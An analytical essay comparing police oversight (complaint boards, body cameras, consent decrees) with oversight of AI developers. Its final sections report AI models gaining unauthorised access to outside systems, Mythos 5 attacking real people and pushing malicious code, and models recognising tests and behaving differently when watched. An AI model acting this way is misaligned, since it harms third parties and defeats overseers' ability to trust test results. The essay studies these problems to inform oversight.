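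Çubukçu and colleagues made a fairer comparison using Chicago's rollout of body cameras, which the city gave to patrol officers one police district at a time between June 2016 and December 2017. They compared the change in findings in districts that had received cameras with the change in districts that were still waiting, much as Krishnamurthy did with cities. They analysed 2,117 complaints from 2013 to 2020, all with a signed affidavit and a finding.

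After cameras arrived, investigators were significantly more likely to sustain a complaint and significantly less likely to close it as "not sustained", which in Chicago means that they had too little evidence to decide. Racial differences in the share of "not sustained" findings also faded. There was no detectable change in how often investigators decided that the allegation was false or that the officer had followed policy. Footage seems to have helped investigators prove some complaints that they would otherwise have left undecided.

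Officers may still have benefited, because knowing that a camera had recorded the incident may have deterred some people from filing false complaints. The study would not have counted those unfiled complaints. It also compared districts with and without cameras, whether or not the officer had switched the camera on, so the effect of having footage of the incident could be larger than the researchers measured.

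Cameras can help investigators even if they do not improve police conduct. Çubukçu and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, in which cameras did not significantly reduce complaints or the use of force.

New York's experience suggests that issuing cameras is not enough. Newsday reports that they became standard for most officers in 2018, and that in the previous ten years the board could not identify 21 percent of the officers in its cases. In the first half of 2026, it closed only 3 percent of full investigations because it could not identify the officer. But according to the City of New York, the share of allegations that the board could decide either way stayed below 55 percent until fiscal year 2022. It reached 77 percent only in the first four months of fiscal 2026. Investigations often take more than a year, which explains some of the lag, and slow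 access to footage may explain some of the rest.

Video can also clear an officer. In one case the board closed in June 2026, a man said an officer had choked him while putting him in a holding cell. Station cameras showed that the man had put his own hands around his neck and that no officer had touched it. Another man said an officer whose camera was off had called him a "loser". Without a recording or an independent witness, the board could not decide who was right.

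But a recording may not settle whether the officer's conduct was allowed. In the first half of 2026, the board fully investigated 1,774 allegations of force and reached a decision on all but about one in nine. It substantiated 82 and found the force within police guidelines in 1,005. Where the rules allow officers a lot of force, better evidence will often show that they complied.

### The wait for footage in New York

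New York's board and police department made an agreement on body-camera footage in 2019, but long waits continued. The department took an average of 79 business days to respond to a request in the third quarter of 2020, up from 33 in the first half of the year, according to Sourced. The board attributed the delay to pandemic staff shortages at the department and said the two agencies had since cleared the backlog. Çubukçu and colleagues cite a news investigation from the same year that found the department had withheld video and paper records in at least a couple of cases, although the law required it to cooperate.

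The department has agreed to provide unredacted footage within 10 days and redacted footage within 25. The New York City Comptroller's audit also found that, for evidence of all kinds, an average of 185 days passed between the board's first request in a case and the arrival of the last item. The board objected that the average included officers' employment histories, which it requests at the end so that they are up to date.

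Police data suggest a much shorter wait, averaging 30 days for the department to provide documents. The department completed 69 percent of requests within 30 days, but 8 percent took more than 90. These data cover only 1,139 of the 3,445 full investigations, so the true average could be quite different. The board may also have caused part of the 185 days by requesting some evidence late. After investigators finished, cases waited another five months on average for review by a panel of board members, so faster police responses would have removed only some of the delay.

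Some requests for footage still take months. At the end of June 2026 the board had 137 outstanding requests, and 26 of them, or 19 percent, were at least 90 days old. The share of all requests that take that long may be lower, because these figures leave out requests the department has already answered, and it may answer most of them within days.

A late recording can still help the board find out what happened, but it may arrive after the deadline for most discipline has passed, as it did in the Feliz case.

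In March 2026 the city announced that the department must release body-camera footage within 30 days of a critical incident. The rule applies when an officer shoots and injures someone, or uses force that causes serious injury or death (Cumming and Hernandez, 2026, *NYPD body-worn camera footage policy standardized*). It might have helped in a case like Feliz's, but it will not help with most complaints, which concern less serious incidents such as a bad search or an insult.

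### When the camera is off

Overseers with immediate access to police files still can't review a recording that an officer never made. In Suffolk County, on Long Island, a civilian committee reviews finished internal affairs investigations. Newsday reports that the committee examined 268 cases over the year to May 2025 and agreed with internal affairs in 87.4 percent of them. But officers had failed to switch on their cameras in 83 incidents. Committee members said they could not agree with internal affairs when it rejected a complaint because video or audio was missing.

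The committee cannot tell from a missing recording whether the officer forgot to switch on the camera or wanted to hide something. If the complaint then fails for lack of evidence, the officer benefits either way. Internal affairs has agreed to treat failure to switch it on as a separate allegation, so investigators can at least hold the officer responsible for the missing evidence.

New York's board already makes findings about officers' use of cameras. The police union, the Police Benevolent Association, complains that 42 percent of the allegations the board substantiated in 2025 were for "minor technicalities". It counts switching on a camera late as one of these, along with minor rudeness and failing to hand out a business card. The complaint is reasonable if an officer was a few seconds late and the camera still captured everything that mattered, but a longer delay could leave the board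 unable to decide a much more serious allegation.

The penalties for improper use of a body camera are often light. The board's July 2026 report lists several officers whom the department disciplined for it in May. Some received training or a warning, and one lost a quarter of a day's vacation. Such penalties may be reasonable for an honest mistake, but they are unlikely to deter an officer who expects the footage to show something that could get them fired.

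## Does oversight work without the power to impose consequences?

Oversight can work without the power to impose consequences, but only while whoever holds that power chooses to use it. In New York, the share of the civilian board's recommendations that the police carried out more than tripled under a new commissioner, with no change in the law. Court orders seem to change police departments more than advice does, but the main study supporting this has a serious flaw. Publicity influences some officers. All of these arrangements depend on politicians, who can take the powers away.

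### Three commissioners under one law

The New York City Comptroller's audit shows how much depends on who the police commissioner is. It covers cases the board sent to the police between January 2024 and May 2025, and the figures below exclude those involving the most serious misconduct.

Edward Caban imposed the recommended discipline or something harsher in 165 of 721 cases (22.9 percent). Thomas Donlon, who was acting commissioner for about ten weeks, did so in 19 of 302 (6.3 percent). Jessica Tisch, who took over in November 2024, did so in 705 of 906 (77.8 percent).

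Caban and Donlon rarely disagreed with the board about what an officer had done. Their department closed 538 of Caban's 721 cases and 283 of Donlon's 302 without reviewing them, saying the legal deadline for discipline was too near. When the department did review a case, it followed the board about 90 percent of the time under Caban, in all 19 cases under Donlon, and 96 percent of the time under Tisch. Most of the gap between the commissioners therefore comes from the administrative rule of closing cases near the deadline.

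From February 2023 to February 2025, the department generally refused to consider cases that arrived with fewer than 60 days (apparently business days) left before the 18-month legal deadline. Tisch dropped the rule on 1 March 2025.

The rule was much stricter than the law. Of Caban's 538 unreviewed cases, 510 arrived with more than 30 business days (six weeks) left. The auditors thought a shortage of department lawyers might have contributed, though the department denied it. The office that reviews the board's cases had 51 staff in fiscal year 2024 and 43 in fiscal year 2025, when Tisch ended the rule. This suggests the department could have reviewed many of the late cases earlier if it had wanted to.

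But the board was slow too. Sixty business days is about 84 calendar days, so a case had to reach the police within roughly 464 days of the incident. The board took an average of 476 days from the complaint to complete a case in which it found misconduct. Its own target was 480 days, so it could meet its target and still miss the police department's cut-off.

Complaints to the board rose by 68 percent between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, while the number of authorised jobs rose by 21 percent. Fewer panels could meet to vote on finished cases because the board had vacant seats, one of which had been empty for more than two years. In fiscal year 2025 the board lacked the money to investigate 1,479 complaints, more than a quarter of those it received, so it closed them without an investigation.

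The Civilian Complaint Review Board publishes its own figures, which cover calendar years and should not be mixed with the comptroller's. By the board's count, the department dismissed 890 cases in 2024 as too close to the deadline, including some that the board had closed more than 60 days before it. The rate at which the department agreed with the board across all cases was 30 percent in 2024, a record low, and 84 percent in 2025. Excluding cases that the board's lawyers prosecute, the rate rose from 26 percent to 86 percent.

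### What the change does to the expected penalty

An officer's expected penalty for an act of misconduct is the chance that the board proves it, multiplied by the chance that the commissioner then imposes a penalty, multiplied by the size of that penalty.

Suppose the board proves one in ten acts of a certain kind and recommends the loss of ten days each time. At Caban's rate, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.229 × 10, or about 0.23 days. At Tisch's rate, it is 0.1 × 0.778 × 10, or about 0.78 days. That is 3.4 times as much, with no change in the board's investigations or the penalty guidelines. To get the same increase through better investigations alone, the board would have to prove 34 percent of these acts.

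The example assumes that officers receive no penalty when the commissioner does not follow the board. This is nearly right, because the three commissioners imposed a lighter penalty in only 14 of 1,929 cases. But even the higher figure is less than one lost day per act, and officers may not know how often the commissioner follows the board. The audit did not examine whether officers behaved better after Tisch ended the rule.

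For the most serious misconduct, the audit reports that the police accepted the board's recommendation in 86 percent of cases (541 of 627), but "accepted" means only that the department served formal charges. At the time of the audit's count, 461 of the 541 cases were still undecided. Plea deals had led to discipline in 64 cases, and in 59 of those the officer received training or a penalty of no more than ten days. The board's own lawyers negotiate these deals, so the leniency does not come only from the commissioner.

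An officer can also escape discipline by leaving the force. In 2024 police killed Win Rozario, a 19-year-old in a mental health crisis. The board approved misconduct charges against two officers, but one retired before his disciplinary trial. Soon after the retirement, in October 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a review of the NYPD's use-of-force policies, according to *Mayor Mamdani orders review of NYPD use of force policies* (Warren, 2026). *Mamdani orders NYPD to review use-of-force practices, increase transparency* (Donaldson, 2026) reports other changes meant to make charges harder to avoid and to give the board more staff.

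Retirement accounts for only a small number of the board's failures. Of the 2,000 less serious cases in the audit, 20 ended because the officer had resigned, retired or died, while the department closed 993 without review. The retirement loophole matters mainly when an officer expects to be fired and has a pension to collect.

Many union contracts let officers appeal discipline to an arbitrator, who can overturn a police chief's decision to fire them. Walker (2021), in *The Justice Department’s Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017*, cites a national survey of arbitrators' decisions. In 333 appeals against dismissal, arbitrators ordered the police to rehire the officer 46 percent of the time. They also shortened 61 percent of the suspensions that officers appealed. These figures cover only officers who appealed, who may have had stronger cases than those who didn't.

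### Advice and court orders

Federal investigations of police departments allow a rough comparison of advice with orders. After finding a pattern of misconduct, the Justice Department can negotiate a consent decree, which usually includes a monitor, or send a technical assistance letter, which recommends changes the police are free to ignore. The George W. Bush administration preferred letters.

*The Evaluation Of Policy Measures To Reduce Police Use Of Force* (Goh, 2020) examined how many people the police killed after each kind of intervention, using data on more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016. Official counts miss about half of these deaths, so Goh used Fatal Encounters, a database that volunteers and researchers built from news reports and public records. Like Krishnamurthy, Goh compared changes over time in places with and without the intervention.

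Police killings fell by 29 percent where a court had appointed a monitor to oversee a consent decree. Decrees without a monitor made no significant difference. Killings rose by 85 percent after departments received advice letters. In a summary of the research, Goh suggests that departments may have seen the letters as a minor reprimand and carried on as before. An AI developer that receives a critical audit is in a similar position if no law requires it to act.

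That explanation could account for killings staying the same, but it is harder to see why a letter would nearly double them. Perhaps officers concluded that the federal government had looked at their worst conduct and done nothing. These departments may also have already been getting worse, and the letters failed to stop it.

The Council on Criminal Justice, apparently referring to this study, says that differing trends before federal intervention compromised its design. Goh's method assumes that, without intervention, killings would have changed by the same proportion in both groups of departments. Suppose police in one group of cities kill ten people a year, and the number is already falling by one each year, while it is steady elsewhere. Three years after a monitor arrives, the number is seven. The method would attribute the 30 percent reduction to the monitor, although it would have happened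 anyway. The Council does not say which way the trends differed, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than 29 percent.

The groups were also small, because only 36 of the departments had any federal intervention and Goh had to divide them between several kinds. A few unusual cities could have produced the 85 percent figure. The unmonitored group may have been too small to show an effect, so a significant result for monitored decrees and an insignificant one for unmonitored decrees do not prove that monitors made the difference.

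Goh also found that killings fell by 27 percent after the Justice Department opened an investigation, almost as much as under a monitored decree. This complicates the case for orders, because an investigation carries the threat of a lawsuit but doesn't order the police to do anything. Much of the benefit may come from that threat, or from a police chief's wish to make changes before the investigators report.

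Walker's history of the federal programme describes how the Justice Department sent advice letters to the police departments in Cleveland in 2002 and Miami in 2003. Either abuse in both departments then grew substantially worse, or the first investigators had missed how bad it was. The Justice Department investigated both again and obtained binding agreements. Walker concludes that major reform of a troubled department may require a court's power to compel it.

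Cincinnati is a more direct example, because the city signed an agreement that a court could make enforceable if the police did not comply. The police chief and some commanders stopped cooperating with the monitoring team, withheld data and ordered one of its members out of police headquarters. In 2005 the monitor told the judge that the department was in "material breach", and the judge made the agreement enforceable by the court. A monitor that could only write reports could have objected to the lack of cooperation, but would have had no way to compel access.

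Enforceable decrees can fail too. Albuquerque had a decree and a monitor, but its police department still had to drop disciplinary cases because they passed a deadline, much as happened in New York. The monitor reported in 2020 that staff had delayed investigations beyond the time limit in the union contract, probably on purpose. The department's board for reviewing uses of force also did not meet for nearly two years.

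*Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?*, from the Manhattan Institute think tank, examines another monitored decree and finds no appreciable effect on police conduct or on how the public saw the department. It calls its evidence preliminary because the city was still carrying out the reforms. A court can order a department to write a policy and train its officers, but finding out whether they follow it takes much longer.

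### Publicity as a punishment

An overseer that cannot punish officers may still be able to embarrass them. After the 2014 ruling that made Chicago's complaint records public, the police union's president warned that officers might face "undue scrutiny from family members, friends, neighbors and even co-workers". The union fought hard to prevent this scrutiny, even though it was not formal discipline.

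In their study of arrests that end without a conviction, Ba and colleagues sorted officers by the number of complaints they had received in 2013. Officers with no complaints improved most clearly. Before the ruling, 20 percent of the verdicts from their arrests were "not guilty". That share fell by 2.3 percentage points after the ruling and was 1.7 points below its pre-ruling level after the union president's letter that August. Among officers with three or more complaints, the share was only 0.5 points lower after the letter, a difference that could easily be chance.

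This suggests that publicity works best on officers with clean records, who need it least. They have a reputation to protect, while officers with many complaints may have little left to lose or may not care. But the contrast is less clear immediately after the ruling, when the "not guilty" share fell by 2.5 points among officers with many complaints, slightly more than among officers with none. The estimate for officers with many complaints is less certain because it is based on about 6,000 arrests, compared with about 38,000 for officers with none.

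The study also had no comparison group, so other events at the time could explain the changes. The union president's letter appeared the same month Michael Brown died in Ferguson, and officers may have been reacting to the protests and national attention instead of the letter.

The large drop in complaints is weaker evidence still. It was concentrated among officers who had received many complaints in 2013, and the period before the ruling included the last four months of that year. Some of those officers had probably had an unusually bad year and would have drawn fewer complaints afterwards even without the ruling. Similarly, complaints against officers who had none in 2013 could only stay at zero or rise, and they did rise slightly.

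Publicity costs little, so even a modest effect could justify it. It could expand substantially in the United States, where Ba and colleagues report that police misconduct records are confidential in 23 states, partly available in 15 and fully public in 12. Publication could do more if it also changed what happens to the worst officers, for example by giving lawyers evidence for lawsuits.

The public also has to learn what the police decided. In New York, the law requires the commissioner to report each penalty to the board, which then tells the person who complained. The police said they had disciplined an officer in 909 cases, but the comptroller's auditors found that the penalty had not been reported in 332 of them. The department replied that it had since supplied all but 11. When the auditors checked the published data in December 2025, 325 were still missing.

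### Reforms after the court leaves

A consent decree is temporary, so its value depends partly on what the police do after it ends. The best evidence comes from follow-up studies of individual cities, which Walker reviews. These studies show whether particular reforms survived, but not what would have happened without a decree.

An evaluation of Pittsburgh's decree found that it had dramatically changed the department's culture and that the new systems for holding officers accountable were fully in effect. Soon after the decree ended, voters elected a mayor who was hostile to it, and progress on accountability and public trust eroded.

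In Cincinnati, a researcher found little or no backsliding on the use of force six years after the agreement ended. Yet by 2018 the police chief and city leaders had abandoned their commitment to the agreement. A study that checks a department only once, a few years after its agreement ends, could miss a reversal like this.

Washington, DC, kept more of its reforms. Eight years after federal oversight ended, reviewers found no evidence that excessive force had returned as a problem. But the department had weakened the rule that officers must report every use of force, and its investigations of force had worsened. The reviewers made 38 recommendations, mostly on secondary matters. Walker suggests that some erosion may be inevitable and that occasional outside checks could correct it.

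The decree that bound the Los Angeles police department from 2001 to 2013 required it to create an internal audit unit. One legal scholar called the auditing programme the decree's most important change, and the department became a national leader in auditing. An audit unit has a better chance of lasting than a single policy because its staff have a continuing reason to look for problems, but it still depends on a chief willing to read the results.

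### The federal withdrawal in 2025

The Justice Department's commitment to consent decrees has changed with the party in power. In April 2025, President Trump gave the department 60 days to review every decree and then change or end those that "unduly impede" police work, according to Sahan Journal.

On 21 May 2025 the Department of Justice announced that it would drop its lawsuits against Louisville and Minneapolis, where police had killed Breonna Taylor and George Floyd in 2020. It also retracted its findings that police in both cities had violated the Constitution, along with its findings against six other forces: Phoenix, Trenton, Memphis, Mount Vernon, Oklahoma City and the Louisiana State Police. The Justice Department argued that its previous leaders had used flawed methods and had wrongly treated statistical disparities as proof of intentional discrimination.

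The proposed decrees for Louisville and Minneapolis never took effect. Officials finished negotiating them only in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and no judge had approved them before the next administration took over. The new officials could therefore withdraw without persuading a court that the police had improved. A judge dismissed the Minneapolis proposal in May, and another dismissed Louisville's on 31 December 2025, as Newsday reports.

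The two cities now allow a comparison between binding and voluntary reform. Minneapolis remains under a separate court-ordered agreement with the Minnesota Department of Human Rights, which the Justice Department considers "more than sufficient" (Michigan Public, 2025). Louisville wrote its own plan and hired a consulting firm to monitor it, but no judge can enforce that plan (Louisville Public Media, 2025). By the end of 2025, the city had begun releasing video of police shootings within ten business days and reducing a backlog of public records requests. Both changes are useful, but neither shows whether the city would discipline officers when doing so was unpopular.

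Louisville's judge, Benjamin Beaton, accepted that the police had committed violations, according to WDRB, a local television station, but left reform to elected officials. At a hearing in January 2025, Louisville Public Media reports, he had worried that a decree would let those officials excuse a change by saying a judge had forced them to make it. His concern is reasonable, and Pittsburgh shows how quickly reforms can fade when local politicians do not consider them their own. But voluntary reform depends even more on those politicians' support.

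### Cost and local control

Police organisations object that decrees are expensive and never seem to end. The Peace Officers Research Association of California's *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026) puts the cost at more than $200 million in Seattle over 13 years, about $150 million in New Orleans over 12 years and $700 million in Chicago over the first six years. The association represents police officers, so it is an interested party, but these are large sums.

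Some of the money would have been well spent even without a decree, for instance on computer systems that a department had neglected for years. Cities may also save on lawsuits. The Council on Criminal Justice cites research that put the cost of the Los Angeles decree at $40 million a year and found that the city recovered much of it through smaller payouts. That seems too optimistic, because Walker reports that settlement costs in civil rights cases fell from $13.1 million in 2002 to $3.3 million in 2006. The saving of about $10 million a year is a quarter of the decree's cost, so better policing would have to justify the rest.

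The association also argues that monitors have a financial reason to find fault, because their work ends when the police comply. That incentive is real, although a judge makes the final decision. The association proposes a five-year limit unless the Justice Department proves in court that violations are continuing. A limit would control costs, but a department that expected to fail could delay until time ran out. Requiring monitors to publish their fees and measure results, which the association partly supports, would address the incentive without rewarding delay.

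The association's claim that other police departments improved on their own is much weaker. Its evidence is that more than 99 percent have never been under a consent decree. But the Justice Department has the staff to investigate only a few of the hundreds of departments it receives requests about, so the lack of a decree is almost no evidence of how a department behaves.

The argument for local control is stronger for everyday discipline. The Council on Criminal Justice, which supports federal investigations, still thinks police chiefs should have the main responsibility for misconduct and keep the power to fire officers. It is unfair to blame chiefs for the conduct of officers they cannot discipline. Some chiefs have found that a decree strengthened their position by helping them get money for training and technology from a reluctant mayor and city council.

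State politicians, however, have also weakened oversight by overriding local choices. In 2018 Nashville's voters created a civilian board that could investigate the police. A 2023 Tennessee law replaced such boards with advisory committees, which must pass complaints to internal affairs. A 2024 Florida law bars cities and counties from giving civilian bodies any role in investigating complaints against officers. Police chiefs and sheriffs there can still set up boards, but they choose the members. Local control is a fair objection to a federal judge running a police department, but it applies equally when a state abolishes a board that a city's voters created.

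## How far does the comparison with AI developers hold?

The comparison holds best where an overseer depends on the organisation it oversees for evidence, expertise and cooperation. That dependence is probably greater with AI developers than with police departments. The lessons about complaints and individual discipline carry over less well, because the most serious AI harms may be rare, may have no victim who can report them, and would usually result from a company's decisions rather than one employee's. AI models may also recognise when they are being tested, a problem with no close parallel in police research.

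### Rare harms and missing complainants

Police misconduct is common enough to count. New York's board closes thousands of complaints a year, and each begins with someone who has suffered or seen something they think was wrong. The harms that developers' safety frameworks mainly address, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, may never have happened. Even killings by police were too rare for Krishnamurthy to detect a modest improvement, and a study of whether audits prevent AI catastrophes would have almost no cases to count.

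The police evidence on deterrence barely applies to catastrophic harms from AI. In Chicago, having a complaint upheld seems to have improved the officer's later conduct. But a finding against a developer after a catastrophe would come too late, so the overseer would have to act before anyone was hurt.

The lesson that complaints should be easy to make also applies less well to AI, because people may not know that an AI system has harmed them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found the cases by searching its own records, then told those affected. One case dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only after gathering files in August for METR, an outside evaluator. An overseer who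 waited for complaints might never have heard of that case. The power to open an investigation without a complaint, which Northern Ireland's ombudsman has, therefore matters more for AI than for policing.

Complaints are still useful for everyday harms, such as a chatbot revealing private information. Smaller failures also occur often enough in tests to be counted. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In Chicago, even unproven complaints helped predict which officers would cost the city money in lawsuits. Small AI failures might similarly help predict serious ones, but this is a guess.

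### Officers and companies

The best-designed police studies follow individual officers, who may lose a promotion or a desirable assignment. When a developer releases a model despite a worrying test result, many people have usually contributed to the decision, and a fine falls mainly on shareholders. Research on disciplining officers is therefore a poor guide to how large a fine must be to change a company's behaviour.

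Police oversight research may be a better guide to the people inside a company than to the company itself. New York officers made better stops once they had to give a supervisor a written reason for each one, and a developer could require the same of a manager who waives a safety test. But the evidence applies less well to AI developers, because officers decided alone and many times a day, while a company makes few release decisions, and makes them collectively.

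The research on whole departments is a closer match because federal investigations, consent decrees and advice letters are all aimed at an organisation. It is also less reliable, since the main findings come from few departments. The idea that orders work better than advice fits companies well, but it is no more certain for them than for the police.

Findings that depend on an officer's career do not apply to AI models, even if the model is compared to an officer and the developer to a police department. A model has no pension to lose, and its developer can retrain or withdraw it.

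### Competition and the threat to leave

A city usually has one police department, which cannot move away, while AI developers compete for customers and can choose where to put their offices and release their products.

Residents may lose protection when police officers respond to scrutiny by doing less, but the public may be safer when an AI developer under scrutiny delays a risky model, unless a less careful rival releases a similar one first. Estimates of the harm from police pulling back therefore do not apply to AI. The finding that scrutiny in a crisis provokes a stronger reaction than routine scrutiny could still apply, because a developer's staff may also become defensive when they fear blame.

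The lesson about court orders applies less well to AI developers because they can threaten to relocate, and a court can enforce an order only where it has jurisdiction. The threat may also make politicians reluctant to regulate. But a developer that moved its offices would still be subject to the laws of the countries where it sells its products.

Strict local rules do not always drive an industry away. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a hearing on research that combined DNA from different organisms. A local review board spent months working on safety rules, and the city adopted requirements that went beyond the federal ones. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. But this is only one city, and Harvard and MIT could hardly have moved elsewhere.

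Publicity could put more pressure on AI developers than on police departments, because customers who read about a developer's misconduct can switch to a competitor, while residents cannot switch to another police department. The lesson about publicity is therefore stronger for AI if enough customers care about safety, but we cannot learn whether they do from research on police.

### Evidence that few outsiders can read

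A trained civilian can watch footage from a holding cell and see whether an officer choked someone. AI evidence is much harder to use. After Anthropic found the fourth incident, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models had done. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A volunteer board could not repeat that work by hand, and using Claude would mean relying on the developer's own model.

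Anthropic had full access to its records, but its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, left out the set that contained the fourth incident. The lesson from police oversight about access to evidence therefore applies more strongly to AI developers, and an outside overseer would need skilled staff and software as well as access.

The risk of capture is probably greater for AI oversight too. Few people can examine an advanced model, and many of them have probably worked for a developer or want to. Northern Ireland's police ombudsman, by contrast, could staff its historical team with people who had never served in the local police.

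Commercial secrecy makes this worse. Developers have good reasons to protect their training methods from rivals, but much as in Northern Ireland, tight controls on evidence can leave investigators doubting that they have seen everything. Secrecy can also extend beyond its original purpose. Issues in Science and Technology describes how US officials after the Second World War accused several nuclear scientists of communist sympathies, then often cited national security to keep relevant information from the scientists' lawyers.

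Civilians' lack of technical knowledge is a stronger objection to civilian oversight of AI than of police, but Cambridge's experience partly answers it. The city's review board met twice a week in the autumn of 1976, and scientists explained their proposed experiments to non-specialists. Ordinary citizens can help decide which risks are acceptable if experts explain them clearly. Checking whether a developer has kept to the rules, however, requires experts.

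### Findings that arrive too late

New York's board took more than 15 months on average to complete a case in which it found misconduct, while new AI models can appear within weeks. Claude Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI recorded, and was the model behind a security incident during AISI's testing in July 2026. By mid-November Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. A board working at New York's average pace would reach a finding about the July incident around November 2027.

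A late finding about a police officer is often still useful because the officer is still at work, but one about an AI model is less useful if the developer has already replaced the model. Even then, the same managers may have built its successor in much the same way. Delay is therefore a bigger problem in overseeing AI developers than in overseeing police, and the case for investigating incidents one at a time is weaker. An overseer may learn more by examining how a developer tests and approves all its models.

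AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee the most advanced systems.

### When a model recognises the test

Police investigators mostly judge real encounters. An officer may behave better on camera, but the encounter is still real. People who test AI models usually have to create an artificial situation and infer from it how the model will behave in real use. If the model can tell the two apart and acts differently, a good test result may be misleading. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

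AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the same figure. Considering the possibility does not mean the model was sure of it, and even certainty would not show that it changed its behaviour.

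Other models can recognise tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of AI activity into tests and real use. The models had a 0.76 to 0.89 chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked to identify tests, the results don't show how often they consider the question unprompted. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the problem is not limited to American models.

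*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) explains why more testing of the same kind does not solve this. It defines the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in real use. If a model deceives its users in 5 percent of tests, and the developer's limit for real use is 10 percent, the model appears to pass. But if the differential is minus 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 5 + 20 = 25 percent.

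Averaging a model's results from tests and real use can hide a difference between the two. If half the data comes from each setting, a model that behaves well in every test and badly in all real use scores 50 percent. So does a model that behaves well half the time in both settings. An auditor has to compare test results with real-use results to tell these models apart.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes behaviour, and even in which direction. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 percent to 53. This was a quick experiment in a single test environment, and peralice calls the results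 very tentative.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model. The model acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39 percent of the other hazardous episodes. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, though. In one episode from the first group, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct response, but it still carried out the unsafe instruction.

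The best evidence against a simple comparison comes from an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which measured how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, so a test could make a model look more dangerous than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, and a false description moved them the other way.

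A model can also excuse harmful actions by reasoning that it is in a test. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

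Overseers should take seriously that dangerous behavior in a test is easier to interpret than good behavior. A model that does something dangerous has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the situation was real. If it behaves well, it may have been trained well or may have recognized the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point about the models that followed Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

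Developers could publish more to help settle such disputes. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs that test awareness shaped a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But the company offered little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

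The possibility that AI models behave differently when they recognize a test weakens the case for copying investigation-focused police oversight. Civilian investigators gain independence by gathering their own evidence. An AI auditor who designs new tests also gains some independence, but may learn only how the model behaves in tests. Records of real use would help, but the developer holds them. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that outsiders with ordinary access to a model can still give it the same task in test-like and realistic settings and compare the results. Looking inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so usually requires the developer's help. Anthropic did this and found such signs in about 26 percent of problems from one coding benchmark, but in under 1 percent of real conversations.

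### The case for finance, aviation and nuclear power

Finance, aviation and nuclear power seem more natural sources of lessons than policing. Their regulators oversee companies, deal with technical evidence and try to prevent rare disasters. In aviation and nuclear power, they can also refuse permission before anything goes wrong, whereas a police oversight board usually starts work after harm has occurred.

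In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues searched all US federal agencies for useful comparisons instead of relying on researchers' intuitions. They scored agencies on the number of restrictions they impose, the share of staff with doctorates, their fines against large companies, and their attention to risk and uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, and several financial regulators scored nearly as high. The aviation and nuclear regulators were also in the top 5 percent. The team offered these agencies as cases to study, without endorsing their methods.

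The police comparison is weakest on unlikely but catastrophic risks, and the search has a gap there too. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tried to measure how much each agency focused on these risks, but discarded the results as invalid. A high score therefore does not show that an agency is good at preventing catastrophes.

Finance also offers ways to protect reviewers inside a company. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) points to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and whose funding does not depend on Congress. At OpenAI in 2024, by contrast, the company's leadership appointed the members of the group that reviewed the safety of its models. Others have proposed self-regulatory organisations modelled on those in finance.

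Police research adds evidence about overseers with little power facing an organisation that resists them. The federal ranking favours agencies with many rules and large fines, and it leaves out city bodies. Many AI overseers are much weaker than those agencies, which makes them more like a police review board than a nuclear regulator. AISI says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. eWeek reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK testing before its release, although AISI did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

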